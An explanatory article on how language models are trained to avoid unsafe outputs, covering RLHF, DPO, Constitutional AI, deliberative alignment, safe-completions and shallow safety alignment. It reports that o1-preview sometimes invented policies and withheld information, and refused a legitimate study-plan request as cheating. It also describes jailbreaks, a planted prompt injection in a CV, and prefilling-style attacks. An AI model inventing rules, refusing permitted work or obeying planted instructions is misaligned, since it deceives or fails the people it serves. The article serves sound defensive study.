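# Training-time and architectural defences against unsafe outputs from language models

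## What is an unsafe output, and where can a defence be placed?

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. Chat assistants and coding tools run on such models. The training that teaches a model about chemistry or software also enables it to write things its developer does not want, such as working instructions for a weapon. Developers can change the model itself, by training it further or building it differently, or they can leave the model unchanged and screen or alter its input and output. The choice affects how well a defence holds up, how much it costs, and who can remove it.

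### How a model produces text

A model handles text as tokens, which are short chunks of characters. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) describes how a model generates text. Given the tokens so far, x₁ to xₙ, the model computes P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁…xₙ), a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again. After "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" might get a probability of 0.95, with the remaining 0.05 spread over thousands of others. A 500-token answer takes 500 rounds, and each chosen token affects the probabilities in later rounds.

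The probabilities come from a neural network, a stack of layers in which simple units connect to the units of the next layer. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, explains that training adjusts the weights whenever the model predicts badly. Most current models are transformers, whose layers combine an attention step, which draws in information from elsewhere in the text, with a step that transforms the representation of each token. Each layer passes the next a vector of numbers for each token, and these vectors are called activations. The model computes new activations for every prompt, but its weights stay the same for all users until someone trains it again.

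A language model's behaviour at each step is a probability distribution, so comparing a model before and after training means comparing distributions. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)], which is the average log ratio of the two probabilities for each token, weighted by P. Suppose that an answer can open in only two ways, with a refusal or with compliance. The original model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the retrained model gives the refusal 0.9 and the compliant opening 0.1. The divergence of the retrained model from the original is 0.9 ln(1.8) + 0.1 ln(0.2), or about 0.37. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical, and it measures how far training has moved a model from where it started. It is not a distance in the everyday sense, because swapping the two models changes the result, here to about 0.51.

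### Why a model continues harmful text

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Over weeks or months, a developer trains the model on billions or trillions of examples, many of them from the web, and rewards it only for assigning a high probability to the token that actually came next. If the data contain recipes for both bread and poison, the model scores worse for predicting either one badly, so training pushes it to continue both with equal fluency. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko trace toxic text, vulnerable code and criminal instructions in model outputs back to the pretraining data.

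Later training changes the model's behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on example prompts paired with the desired answers. In reinforcement learning, the model's own answers receive scores, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Safety training is the part of this training that aims at safe outputs. In the simplest case, it makes a refusal likely and a harmful continuation unlikely after a harmful request. The knowledge behind the harmful continuation may well remain in the weights, so attackers have something to gain by bypassing the refusal.

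### What makes an output unsafe

A model's output is unsafe if it breaks the developer's safety policy. Outputs include actions as well as text, because many models now work as agents that can run code, send messages or edit files. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko describe unsafe outputs as a subset of all possible responses that the developer expects the model to avoid.

The boundary of the set is less clear than the notation suggests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a user who asks about weaknesses in national responses to biological threats. The answer could help a student or a health official, but it could also help an attacker. Policy settles such cases, and it can differ between products built on the same weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as one model under two sets of safeguards. Fable, the general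 release, blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos permits more of them for vetted users. The same answer can therefore violate policy in Fable and be allowed in Mythos.

### Open requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections

In the simplest case, a user asks directly for something harmful. Ordinary safety training prepares a model for this, since its examples are mostly such requests and suitable refusals.

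A jailbreak is an input built to make a safety-trained model produce an unsafe output. In *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), a survey of jailbreaks and defences, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) define it as rewriting a harmful prompt that the model would refuse into one that it answers. A judge decides whether the attack worked by comparing the answer with the original request, because the rewritten prompt may no longer show what the attacker wanted.

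In a prompt injection, a third party plants an instruction in material that the model was only meant to read, such as a web page or an email. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter uses a model to score job applications, and one applicant's CV contains a line, hidden from the recruiter, that tells the model to approve it.

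Jailbreaks and prompt injections overlap, and people often use the words interchangeably. *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection, defines a jailbreak by its goal and target, and an injection by its method. A jailbreak attacks the model's safety training to get content the model was trained to refuse. In an injection, the attacker's text overrides the instructions of an application or a user. Making a translation tool write computer code is an injection, even if the code is harmless. A disguised request for dangerous instructions, sent to a model with no application around it, is a jailbreak but not an injection, because it overrides nobody's instructions. A planted line that gets a model to write malware would be both.

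A model should refuse a jailbreak, because the user is the adversary, but it should ignore the text planted in an injection and finish the task, because there the user is the victim. If a recruiter's model refused to process every suspicious CV, any applicant could halt the recruiter's work. Safety training that teaches refusal therefore does little against injections. David C says injections are hard to prevent because a language model receives a single stream of tokens and predicts the next one, whereas a database engine can keep instructions and data apart. He doubts that anyone will ever prevent them as completely as programmers prevented the similar attack on databases.

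Looser usage also affects what published figures measure. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an update to the report's first edition, uses "prompt injection" for any input designed to circumvent safeguards, so its statistics under that name do not isolate attacks by third parties.

### One request, and the places to stop it

Suppose someone asks a public assistant for working instructions for a weapon. The developer's earliest chance to prevent an answer was when it assembled the pretraining data, because a model trained without the relevant material has less to draw on. Filtering that data is difficult, since the datasets are enormous and whether a document is harmful often depends on context. Bengio and colleagues add that filtering seems to work better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing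 offensive text.

In later training, the developer can teach the model to refuse, train it on attacks so that it resists them (adversarial training), or try to suppress dangerous knowledge it has already absorbed (unlearning). The developer can also change the architecture, meaning the design of the network, for example by building in a signal that marks which tokens are instructions and which are data, the separation that David C finds missing. That would help more against a planted instruction than against the open request for a weapon, because there the harmful text really is the user's instruction.

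All of this is settled before the user sends a request. The remaining defences operate around the model once the request arrives. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes such defences for an earlier model, Claude Fable 5. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, check the request for potentially harmful cybersecurity tasks and the output for harmful material. If they block a request, the system notifies the user and sends the request to a less capable model. If the request gets through, Fable's own training to decline dangerous tasks still applies. Anthropic also analyses patterns of misuse afterwards, which can reveal repeat attackers but cannot withdraw answers already given.

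| Place | What the defence does | Does it change the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Removes harmful material before the model learns from it | Yes |
| Later training | Makes safe answers likelier, or suppresses knowledge | Yes |
| Architecture | Builds in a separation, for example of instructions from data | Yes |
| Prompt | Screens, alters or adds to the text before the model reads it | No |
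| Answer | Checks or rewrites the text before the user sees it | No |

An input-preprocessing defence acts on the prompt, and an output filter is a separate classifier that checks the answer. Other methods act between these two points, monitoring the activations while the model generates its answer or adjusting the token probabilities at each step. Xu, Hu and colleagues put these in a separate category. They can leave the weights unchanged, but they generally need access to the model's internals, which an outside customer rarely has.

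A defender's options depend largely on their access to the model. A business that rents a model over the internet cannot retrain it, as Xu, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety Context Injection*, and has to work with the prompt and the answer. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and retrain. A filter on the developer's servers does not cover a copy running on someone else's machine, so only defences built into the weights go along with the download, and the new owner can train those weights further.

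Where a defence is placed also affects how much work it takes to run and maintain. Of the twenty defences that Xu, Hu and colleagues tabulate, seven retrain the model. They say this adds very little overhead to each request, but the developer must repeat the work for each new model. Defences outside the model are easier to move between models and quicker to revise, though many add computation to each request. After the US government learned in June 2026 of a way past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier within weeks that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic later retrained a different classifier to block fewer harmless questions about biology, as it reports in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

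Developers use several layers of defence because each one misses some attacks. If a filter missed 10% of attacks and the model behind it failed to block 10% of those that reached it, only 1% would succeed, provided that the two failed independently. Their failures may not be independent, because an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces, can target each layer in turn. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which such attacks got through several layers.

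### Measuring a defence

Three numbers recur in the research. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that produce an unsafe output. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses, usually requests that resemble harmful ones. A capability score is the share of ordinary tasks, such as mathematics problems or exam questions, that the model gets right. Over-refusal and capability together describe a model's utility, which is how willing and able it is to do legitimate work.

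The attack success rate is not a sufficient measure on its own, as an example with invented numbers shows. Four models each receive 100 attacks, 200 harmless requests on sensitive subjects, and 100 exam questions.

| Invented model | Attack success rate | Over-refusal rate | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 90% | 0% | 80% |
| Refuses everything | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Refuses anything on a sensitive subject | 3% | 70% | 80% |
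| Careful safety training | 8% | 5% | 79% |

The model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, but its capability score shows that it is useless. The capability score does not reveal the third model's fault, because exam questions on algebra never touch a sensitive subject. A nurse asking about overdoses would find that model nearly as useless as the second, and only the over-refusal rate measures this problem. Xu, Hu and colleagues warn that real evaluations can also label a defence "robust" when it always returns safe-looking, uninformative answers. They found that 20 of 28 earlier benchmarks and surveys judged jailbreaks by attack success rate alone.

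The attack success rate also depends heavily on whether testers count single attempts or sets of attempts. For models released between April 2024 and July 2025, Bengio and colleagues put the success rate of skilled attackers at about half when they had ten tries. If tries were independent, a model that failed on only 7% of single attempts would fail at least once in ten attempts about 52% of the time. Real attackers learn from their failures, so this calculation is only a rough guide, but it shows how the same model can have a low success rate per attempt and a high one over ten. The choice of attacks matters just as much, because a low rate against a fixed list of old attacks is little evidence that the model would withstand adaptive ones.

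A model can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another. Anthropic found in tests that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics but responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Adding safety instructions to the system prompt, the text a developer places before every conversation, improved its handling of harmful requests without changing the weights.

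## How does alignment training teach a model to answer safely?

Alignment training, which includes safety training, brings a pretrained model's behaviour closer to what its developer wants. The methods changed considerably between 2022 and 2025. At first, developers supplied example answers, or judgements about which of two answers was better, and left the model to infer the rule. Later, they trained models on the text of the safety policy itself and began to score answers by how helpful they were while still following the policy.

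### Supervised fine-tuning on refusals

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes the example answers that people have written more probable, token by token. The quantity that training minimises is

L = −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt, yₜ is each token of the written answer in turn, and π is the probability that the model gives it. For a harmful prompt, the written answer is a refusal. If the model gives the next token of the refusal a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the total, and at 0.9 it adds only 0.11. The formula has no term for harm. The model sees which words people wrote after which prompts, and it may generalise from them well or badly.

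Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used SFT as the first step in turning GPT-3, an OpenAI model that could only continue text, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. Contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts for the SFT set. They put helpfulness first even when a request was potentially harmful, so this was not yet refusal training. Any other rule would have required difficult design decisions, which the team left for later. Developers did make those decisions afterwards. According to Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, OpenAI's ChatGPT models were traditionally meant to comply fully with any request classed as safe and refuse outright any classed as unsafe.

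SFT is limited in practice because good answers take time to write. It also gives the model no examples of bad answers marked as bad.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

People often find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes use of this. For each prompt the SFT model writes several answers and a person ranks them. Ouyang and colleagues showed their contractors four to nine answers at a time, so one ranking gave between 6 and 36 pairs. The developer then trains a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score r(x, y) that predicts these choices. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is

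P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

People are equally likely to choose either of two answers with equal scores, and they prefer an answer that scores 2 points higher about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the answer that won a comparison and y_l is the one that lost.

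In the last stage, the reward model supplies the scores for reinforcement learning (RL). The objective is

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β D(π‖π_ref)

where E is an average over prompts and answers, π is the model in training, π_ref is the SFT model it started from, and D is the KL divergence between them. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain why the penalty matters. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it was trained on, so a language model that drifts too far can collect high scores for poor answers. The penalty also stops the model from giving one high-scoring answer to everything.

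The coefficient β sets how strongly the penalty keeps the model close to the starting model, π_ref. The objective has an exact solution, in which each answer's probability is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Suppose a model can only refuse or comply with a harmful request, starts with a probability of 0.5 for each, and earns a reward of 1 for refusing and 0 for complying. The optimal refusal probability is 0.88 with β at 0.5, and above 0.9999 with β at 0.1. But if the starting model refuses with a probability of only 0.01, the optimal refusal probability with β at 0.5 is about 0.07. Because the outcome depends heavily on the starting model, SFT on refusals makes the later RL easier.

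InstructGPT improved on GPT-3 more as an assistant than in safety. Contractors preferred its answers to those of GPT-3 at the same size 85% of the time, and they still preferred its answers when it had less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. When instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but it did not improve significantly on tests of bias.

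The human judgements were also noisy. Any two contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons, and a reward model predicted the choices of people outside its training group about 70% of the time. Early in the project, the contractors rated whether an answer was "potentially harmful". Ouyang and colleagues dropped this rating because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the text.

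### Direct preference optimization

RLHF needs a separate reward model, and it has to draw fresh answers from the language model throughout the RL stage. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to pursue the same objective without either. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), takes the exact solution above and rearranges it to give the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

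Z(x) is the factor that makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, which is impractical. However, the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Z(x) is identical for both, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that depends on the language model alone:

L = −E[log σ(β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])]

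In a safety example, y_w might be a refusal and y_l a harmful answer. Before training, π equals π_ref, both logarithms are zero, and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the refusal and divides the probability of the harmful answer by 1,000. With β at 0.1, the quantity inside σ becomes 0.1 × (ln 2 + ln 1000), or about 0.76, and the loss falls to 0.38. Each update gives more weight to pairs the model still ranks in the wrong order. In experiments without this weighting, the model could degenerate.

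DPO matched or beat RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising text and answering in dialogue, on models of up to 6 billion parameters. Those tests measured style and answer quality more than resistance to harmful requests. DPO made preference training much simpler, but a person or an automated system still has to decide which answer in each pair is better.

### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022) proposed replacing human labels on harm with labels from a model guided by about ten written principles, called a constitution. Anthropic's earlier assistant, trained on human comparisons for both helpfulness and harm, often refused to answer controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could remain evasive for the rest of the conversation. The crowdworkers who labelled its training data had rewarded evasive answers.

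In the first of two training stages, a model trained only to be helpful answers prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful replies, and it often complies. The developer then prompts the same model to criticise its answer using a randomly chosen principle and to revise it. In one example, the model first agrees to help a user get into a neighbour's wifi. The critique is that this would invade the neighbour's privacy, and the revised answer advises against it. After several rounds, the developer fine-tunes a pretrained model on the final revisions. This shifts the model towards safe answers before the second stage, reinforcement learning (RL), so RL requires less exploration.

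In the second stage, the fine-tuned model generates two answers to each harmful prompt. A model then picks the better answer according to a given principle, in a multiple-choice format. These choices replace human labels on harm. The developer mixes them with human comparisons for helpfulness, trains a reward model on the mixture, and runs RL as in RLHF.

Crowdworkers compared the resulting 52-billion-parameter models with models trained on human feedback. At a given level of helpfulness, the models trained with AI feedback were less harmful. However, the raters were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, which favours a method designed to remove evasion. Bai and colleagues also use this instruction to explain why their older models, trained with and without labels on harm, did not differ more in harmlessness.

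A short list of principles is also easier to inspect and revise than tens of thousands of private labels. Bai and colleagues admit that they chose their principles in a fairly ad hoc way and that using AI for more of the supervision could make decisions harder to see.

### Safe RLHF

Constitutional AI puts both kinds of comparison into one reward model, so a single score has to settle how much harm a given amount of help is worth. Safe RLHF, which Dai, Pan and colleagues proposed in 2023, keeps the two apart. Yuan and colleagues describe it as treating safety as a cost with a Lagrangian constraint. In general form, the problem is to

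maximise E[r(x, y)] subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ d

where r measures helpfulness, c measures harm, and d is the most harm the developer will accept on average. The standard technique turns the limit into a penalty, E[r] − λ(E[c] − d), and adjusts the multiplier λ during training. While average harm is above d, λ rises and harm becomes more expensive. Once harm falls below d, λ can shrink again.

Suppose the harm limit is 0.1. Model A has a helpfulness of 0.8 and a harm of 0.3, while model B has a helpfulness of 0.6 and a harm of 0.05. When λ, the weight on harm, is 0.5, A scores 0.70 and B scores 0.625, so training favours A. Because A exceeds the limit, λ rises. At λ = 1, A scores 0.60 and B scores 0.65, so training shifts towards B. The developer sets the limit, and the algorithm finds the value of λ that enforces it. However, the limit applies to average harm, so a model can satisfy it and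 still produce an occasional severe failure.

### Deliberative alignment

The first reasoning models, which work through a problem in a written chain of thought before answering, gave developers another option. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (December 2024), published with its o-series of reasoning models, criticises earlier training for making the model answer at once, even in difficult cases, and work out the rules from examples. Even in Constitutional AI, the principles only help to produce the labels, and the final model never trains on their text.

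Deliberative alignment trains the model on reasoning that refers to a written safety policy. OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. For each safety-related prompt, it places the relevant part of the policy in the system prompt and has the model respond. The model can then quote the policy in its chain of thought and apply it to the request. A second model, which also has the policy, filters out poor responses. OpenAI then deletes the policy from the prompt and fine-tunes the model on the user's request, the chain of thought and the answer. Without the policy in the prompt, training pushes the model to recall the relevant rules from memory. A final round of RL uses a reward model that can read the policy.

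Yuan and colleagues, who later used the same procedure, give an example in which a user asks whether they could pay for gum and walk out of a shop with earbuds hidden in their bag. The chain of thought classifies this as a request for help with theft, cites the policy against such help, and outlines a refusal. The answer then declines and suggests saving up for the earbuds. Developers can produce many such examples because no person has to write or label the reasoning.

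OpenAI reported that o1, its first full model trained this way, resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro while refusing fewer harmless requests. The o1 system card (OpenAI, 2024) gives figures for o1 and GPT-4o.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to difficult harmful requests | 71.3% | 92% |
| Safe answers in toxic conversations from real users | 94.5% | 98% |
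| Harmless requests that sound harmful, answered | 92.4% | 94% |
| Safe answers to requests with images | 99% | 96% |
| Harmless requests with images, answered | 48% | 96% |

o1's largest gains over GPT-4o were on difficult harmful requests and on harmless requests with images. On requests with images, o1 was slightly less safe, but GPT-4o had refused about half of the harmless ones. The two models differ in much more than their safety training, so the table cannot show how much of the improvement came from deliberative alignment.

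A model that recalls its rules from memory can also misremember them. OpenAI's automated monitor flagged 0.17% of about 100,000 responses from o1-preview, an earlier version of o1, as deceptive. In about half of these, the model had invented a policy and then withheld information to comply with it. In a similar case, a user asked o1 for help with a study plan for a university application, and the model refused after concluding in its chain of thought that this would be cheating.

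Tests on open models give a better idea of what deliberative alignment adds, since they compare the same model before and after training. *STAIR* (2025) reports results for two such models on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests that scores answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores for safer ones. On plain requests, one model's score rose from 0.56 to 0.98 and the other's from 0.68 to 0.90. Against one automated jailbreak method, the first rose from 0.30 to 0.58 but the second only from 0.34 to 0.38. *STAIR* promotes a competing method, so these results may understate what deliberative alignment can do. Researchers who wanted to reproduce deliberative alignment had to write their own policies, because earlier studies had not published any. *STAR-1* (2025) combined the published usage rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic into eight policies and used the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to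 generate about a thousand examples.

The LessWrong essay *On Deliberative Alignment* praises the method for teaching a model to follow written rules but doubts that it could serve as a main alignment strategy. Time to think helps a model avoid mistakes if it already shares the developer's aims, but better reasoning could make matters worse if it does not, or if the rules are wrong. The essay also notes that the jailbreaks used in testing were designed against models that do not deliberate. The *STAIR* results are consistent with that concern, since both models improved less against a jailbreak method that adjusts its prompts to the model's replies than on plain requests.

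### Safe-completions

Refusal training has another weakness that reasoning does not remove. The model decides whether to answer based on what the user seems to intend, but it often has no way of knowing what the user actually intends. Yuan and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 two requests for the same technical details about igniting pyrotechnics. It fully answered the one that read like a neutral engineering question but refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. Many questions in biology and cybersecurity are dual-use, meaning that the same answer could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. A developer who can only choose between answering and refusing such questions must either turn away honest users or give details to dishonest ones.

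Safe-completion training, which OpenAI built into GPT-5 in August 2025, focuses on the model's answer rather than the user's request. OpenAI also changed its rule for illicit behaviour, which used to depend on whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The rule now depends on whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. The model can give a general account of how car thieves operate, but not a specific procedure. It should still decline if a user openly states an intention to cause harm, even when the information is harmless in itself.

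The SFT stage follows deliberative alignment, with the policy in the prompt while the model generates examples and absent when it trains on them. The difference is that the model learns to choose among three kinds of response:

- a direct answer, when the request is harmless
- a safe-completion, meaning general guidance without operational detail, when the policy restricts the content but does not forbid it altogether
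- a refusal with redirection, which gives a brief reason and suggests a constructive alternative, when even partial help would be unsafe

In the RL stage, two reward models score each answer from 0 to 1. The safety score s is 1 for an answer that complies fully with the policy, 0 for a severe or clear violation, and something in between for a minor one. The helpfulness score h can be high when the answer does what the user asked, or when it serves the user's wider interests, for example through a well-explained refusal and a useful alternative. The reward is the product, r = h × s. The invented scores below show how this works for one dual-use request.

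| Answer | Helpfulness h | Safety s | Reward h × s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Borderline answer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Safe partial help | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

Multiplying the two scores matters because adding them would give full compliance a reward of 1.0 and a bare refusal 1.1, almost a tie. With multiplication, a clearly unsafe answer gets a low reward however helpful it is, and a bare refusal gets so little that training pushes the model towards better answers. The rule also applies to each answer separately, whereas the limit in Safe RLHF applies to an average. Multiplication still allows some trading between help and harm. An answer with a helpfulness of 0.9 and a safety score of 0.7 would get 0.63 and beat the safe partial answer, so a lenient safety grader would teach the model to commit minor violations.

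Yuan and colleagues tested the method on two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair had the same architecture and amount of safety training, and differed only in whether that training used refusals or safe-completions. The production pair was o3, trained with refusals, and the reasoning version of GPT-5, trained with safe-completions. This pair is closer to what users encountered, but GPT-5 was also newer and more capable than o3.

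The main test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, with four answers per prompt graded by a reasoning model. In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on benign and malicious ones. However, the safe-completion model gave slightly more unsafe answers to malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably less severe. GPT-5 was safer than o3 on all three kinds of prompt, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

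Helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than a point on a four-point scale in the controlled pair. Part of that gain comes from the scale, which gives an outright refusal the lowest mark and a refusal with safety advice a higher one.

To check the automated grades, three to five people judged each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy or the names of the models.

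| Human judgement | Controlled: refusal | Controlled: safe-completion | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Judged more helpful | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.56 |

The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties. The controlled pair is the cleaner evidence, and its gain in helpfulness is much larger than its gain in safety. The number of answers that reviewers placed in the lowest safety category also fell, by a third in the controlled pair and by half from o3 to GPT-5.

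A separate test used 620 prompts related to biological risk. In the controlled pair, safety stayed level and helpfulness rose by about half a point. The production pair differed more in how severe their failures were. Of GPT-5's unsafe answers, 14.7% carried moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. This suggests that when GPT-5 broke the policy, its answers were usually less harmful than o3's, though the test cannot separate the effect of the new training from that of other differences between the two models.

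### Does reasoning before answering make a model safer?

Deliberative alignment and safe-completions both rely on a chain of thought, so it matters whether the reasoning contributes to safety. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, tested 32 open models from 13 families. The three safest were all reasoning models: two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models and one of Alibaba's Qwen3-Next models. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that reasoning gives a substantial safety advantage. A ranking across families is weak evidence for that, because companies also differ in how much safety training they do.

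Some models can run with reasoning switched on or off, so the two modes can be compared using the same weights. The table gives attack success rates for four of these models on SorryBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, measured without the study's additional attacks on the chain of thought.

| Model | Reasoning on: unsafe thoughts or answer | Reasoning on: unsafe answer | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
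| Qwen3-8B | 15.63% | 11.48% | 8.79% |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.88% | 13.30% | 7.03% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 15.43% | 9.25% | 6.47% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 12.31% | 9.12% | 14.92% |
| Average | 16.31% | 10.79% | 9.30% |

Reasoning made these models less safe on average when unsafe material anywhere in the output is counted. Much of the difference comes from chains of thought that contain harmful material before the model refuses. For a service that hides the chain of thought, the relevant comparison is between 10.79% and 9.30%. On that measure, the average difference is small, and the three Qwen models did worse with reasoning while GLM-4.5-Air did better.

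Reasoning was more useful against attacks that tamper with the model's reply instead of the user's prompt. On one benchmark, the strongest of these attacks succeeded 0% of the time against the larger GPT-OSS model with extended reasoning and 35.2% of the time in its fast mode. Li and colleagues found that a long chain of thought gave the model a chance to detect that its answer was becoming unsafe and change it. But reasoning ability does not automatically make a model safer. When DeepSeek trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on reasoning examples, the success rate of one class of prompt attack rose from 7.9% to 58.6%.

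The content of a model's reasoning seems to matter more than whether it reasons at all. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReSA, a method that trains a model to write a short summary of the answer it would give, check the summary against a safety policy, and only then reply or refuse. The model checks its intended answer because a jailbreak can disguise the purpose of a request, but the harm often becomes obvious once someone tries to answer it. The user sees only the final reply. The training set has about 80,000 examples, including harmless requests phrased like jailbreaks, so that the model does not learn to refuse based on style alone.

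Cao and colleagues tested models on StrongREJECT, averaging the results for plain requests and seven kinds of jailbreak. A classifier judged 65% of the original 8-billion-parameter Llama model's answers to be safe, compared with 96% after SFT on the ReSA data and over 99% after RL. This classifier was not used in training, unlike another of the study's graders, which also supplied the RL reward. Ordinary SFT on 262,000 examples from a public jailbreak dataset reached only 85%. ReSA trained on just 63,000 examples from the same dataset still did better than ordinary SFT against several kinds of attack. This is good evidence that checking a draft helps, since the extra safety did not come from more data or different attacks.

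Refusals of harmless requests fell on average, but one 7-billion-parameter model refused more harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks. Both models lost a few points on reasoning tests. Cao and colleagues also built their own version of deliberative alignment and tested it against two kinds of jailbreak. It gave safe answers 90% of the time, compared with 93% for ReSA after SFT. This narrow margin depends on how well they reproduced OpenAI's method.

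Writing a draft increased the 7-billion-parameter model's total running time on mathematics problems from 58 to 77 seconds, though a variant that skips the check on ordinary questions took only 62. On harmful requests, ReSA was faster than the original model because a refusal is shorter than a harmful answer. The draft can contain harmful material, which a provider would need to hide. The RL version largely removed this problem by also rewarding the safety of the draft.

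A model that has learned to reason about safety can still keep some of its old behaviour. Earlier research had found ordinary refusal training to be shallow, with much of its effect in the first few tokens of the answer. Deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about safety before it answers, was supposed to go deeper. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) used seven reasoning models as teachers for six non-reasoning models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The students learned to write safety reasoning but still gave unsafe answers, often after a chain of thought that looked reasonable. A larger or safer teacher did not reliably produce a safer student.

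Pathmanathan and Huang drew eight answers to each harmful prompt and found that many prompts that had produced an unsafe answer the first time produced safe ones more than half the time. The unsafe answers also had a lower average KL divergence between the trained student and the same model before training, which means the student tended to fail where training had changed it less.

Pathmanathan and Huang used this to pick whichever of the eight answers had activations that differed most from those of the original model. Compared with taking a single answer, this reduced attack success rates by 28% to 35% on average across three benchmarks. Scores also fell by about 8% on a mathematics test and 11% on a general knowledge test, and each request required eight answers and a second model in memory.

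## Why does ordinary safety training leave gaps?

Safety-trained models tend to refuse with the same few phrases. Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training works mainly through these openings, changing the probabilities of an answer's first few tokens and leaving those of later tokens close to what they were after pretraining. They call this shallow safety alignment, and it would explain why different kinds of attack succeed against models that refuse almost every plain harmful request.

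### How far into an answer does the training reach?

The probability of a whole harmful answer h to a prompt x is a product:

π(h | x) = π(h₁ | x) × π(h₂h₃… | x, h₁)

Here h₁ is the first token of the harmful answer. Suppose the first factor is 0.5 in a pretrained model and the second is 0.8, so the harmful answer has a probability of 0.4. Training that lowers the first factor to 0.001 reduces this probability to 0.0008, and the model will do much better on a test of plain requests. But the second factor is still 0.8, so if the model does produce h₁, it is as likely to continue with the harmful answer as it was before training.

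To look for this pattern, Qi and colleagues paired the 330 instructions with harmful answers. At each position in an answer, they computed the KL divergence between the next-token predictions of a safety-trained model and its pretrained version, given the same preceding text. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later in both model families they tested, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma.

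To test how much a refusal's opening can achieve by itself, they also gave pretrained models, which had no safety training, the first words of a refusal and let them finish the answer.

| Opening supplied | Harmful answers, Llama-2-7B | Harmful answers, Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

When given the longest refusal opening to continue, the pretrained Gemma model gave harmful answers less often than its safety-trained version, which gave them 2.1% of the time without a supplied opening. People who begin by declining seldom go on to comply, and a model learns this pattern from ordinary text. Safety training can therefore produce good scores by making a refusal opening likely and changing little else.

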